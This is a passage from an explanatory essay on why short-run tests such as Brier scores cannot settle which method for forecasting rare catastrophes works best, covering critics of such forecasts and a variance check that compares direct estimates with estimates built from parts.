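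The test also could not show which method is better for rare catastrophes. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe next year at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. If nothing happens, their Brier scores are both almost perfect and differ by less than 0.0001. The subquestions improved the AI forecaster's score by 0.009, about 90 times as much, and 500 questions were barely enough to detect that improvement.

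Some critics reject such forecasts regardless of how experts produce them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that forecasts of rare or unique events should not inform policy unless the systems involved are purely physical. Hickman (2024), who works at Metaculus but was giving her own view, disagrees in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, and a year of ransomware data would not settle the disagreement.

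The method that worked better for ransomware also might not work better for catastrophes. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to misjudge very small numbers, such as one in 10 million, as well as very large ones, which is a reason to divide a question about catastrophe into parts. But they did not test very small numbers, and the parts may be just as hard to estimate as the whole.

One recommended check doesn't require waiting for the outcome. Before choosing a method, an assessor can ask one group of people to estimate the total directly and another to estimate the parts, then see how widely each group's answers vary. If the direct estimates vary less than the estimates of the parts or the totals calculated from them, the assessor should use the direct estimates. Most developers have the resources to run this check, but it can't detect an error that everyone makes.
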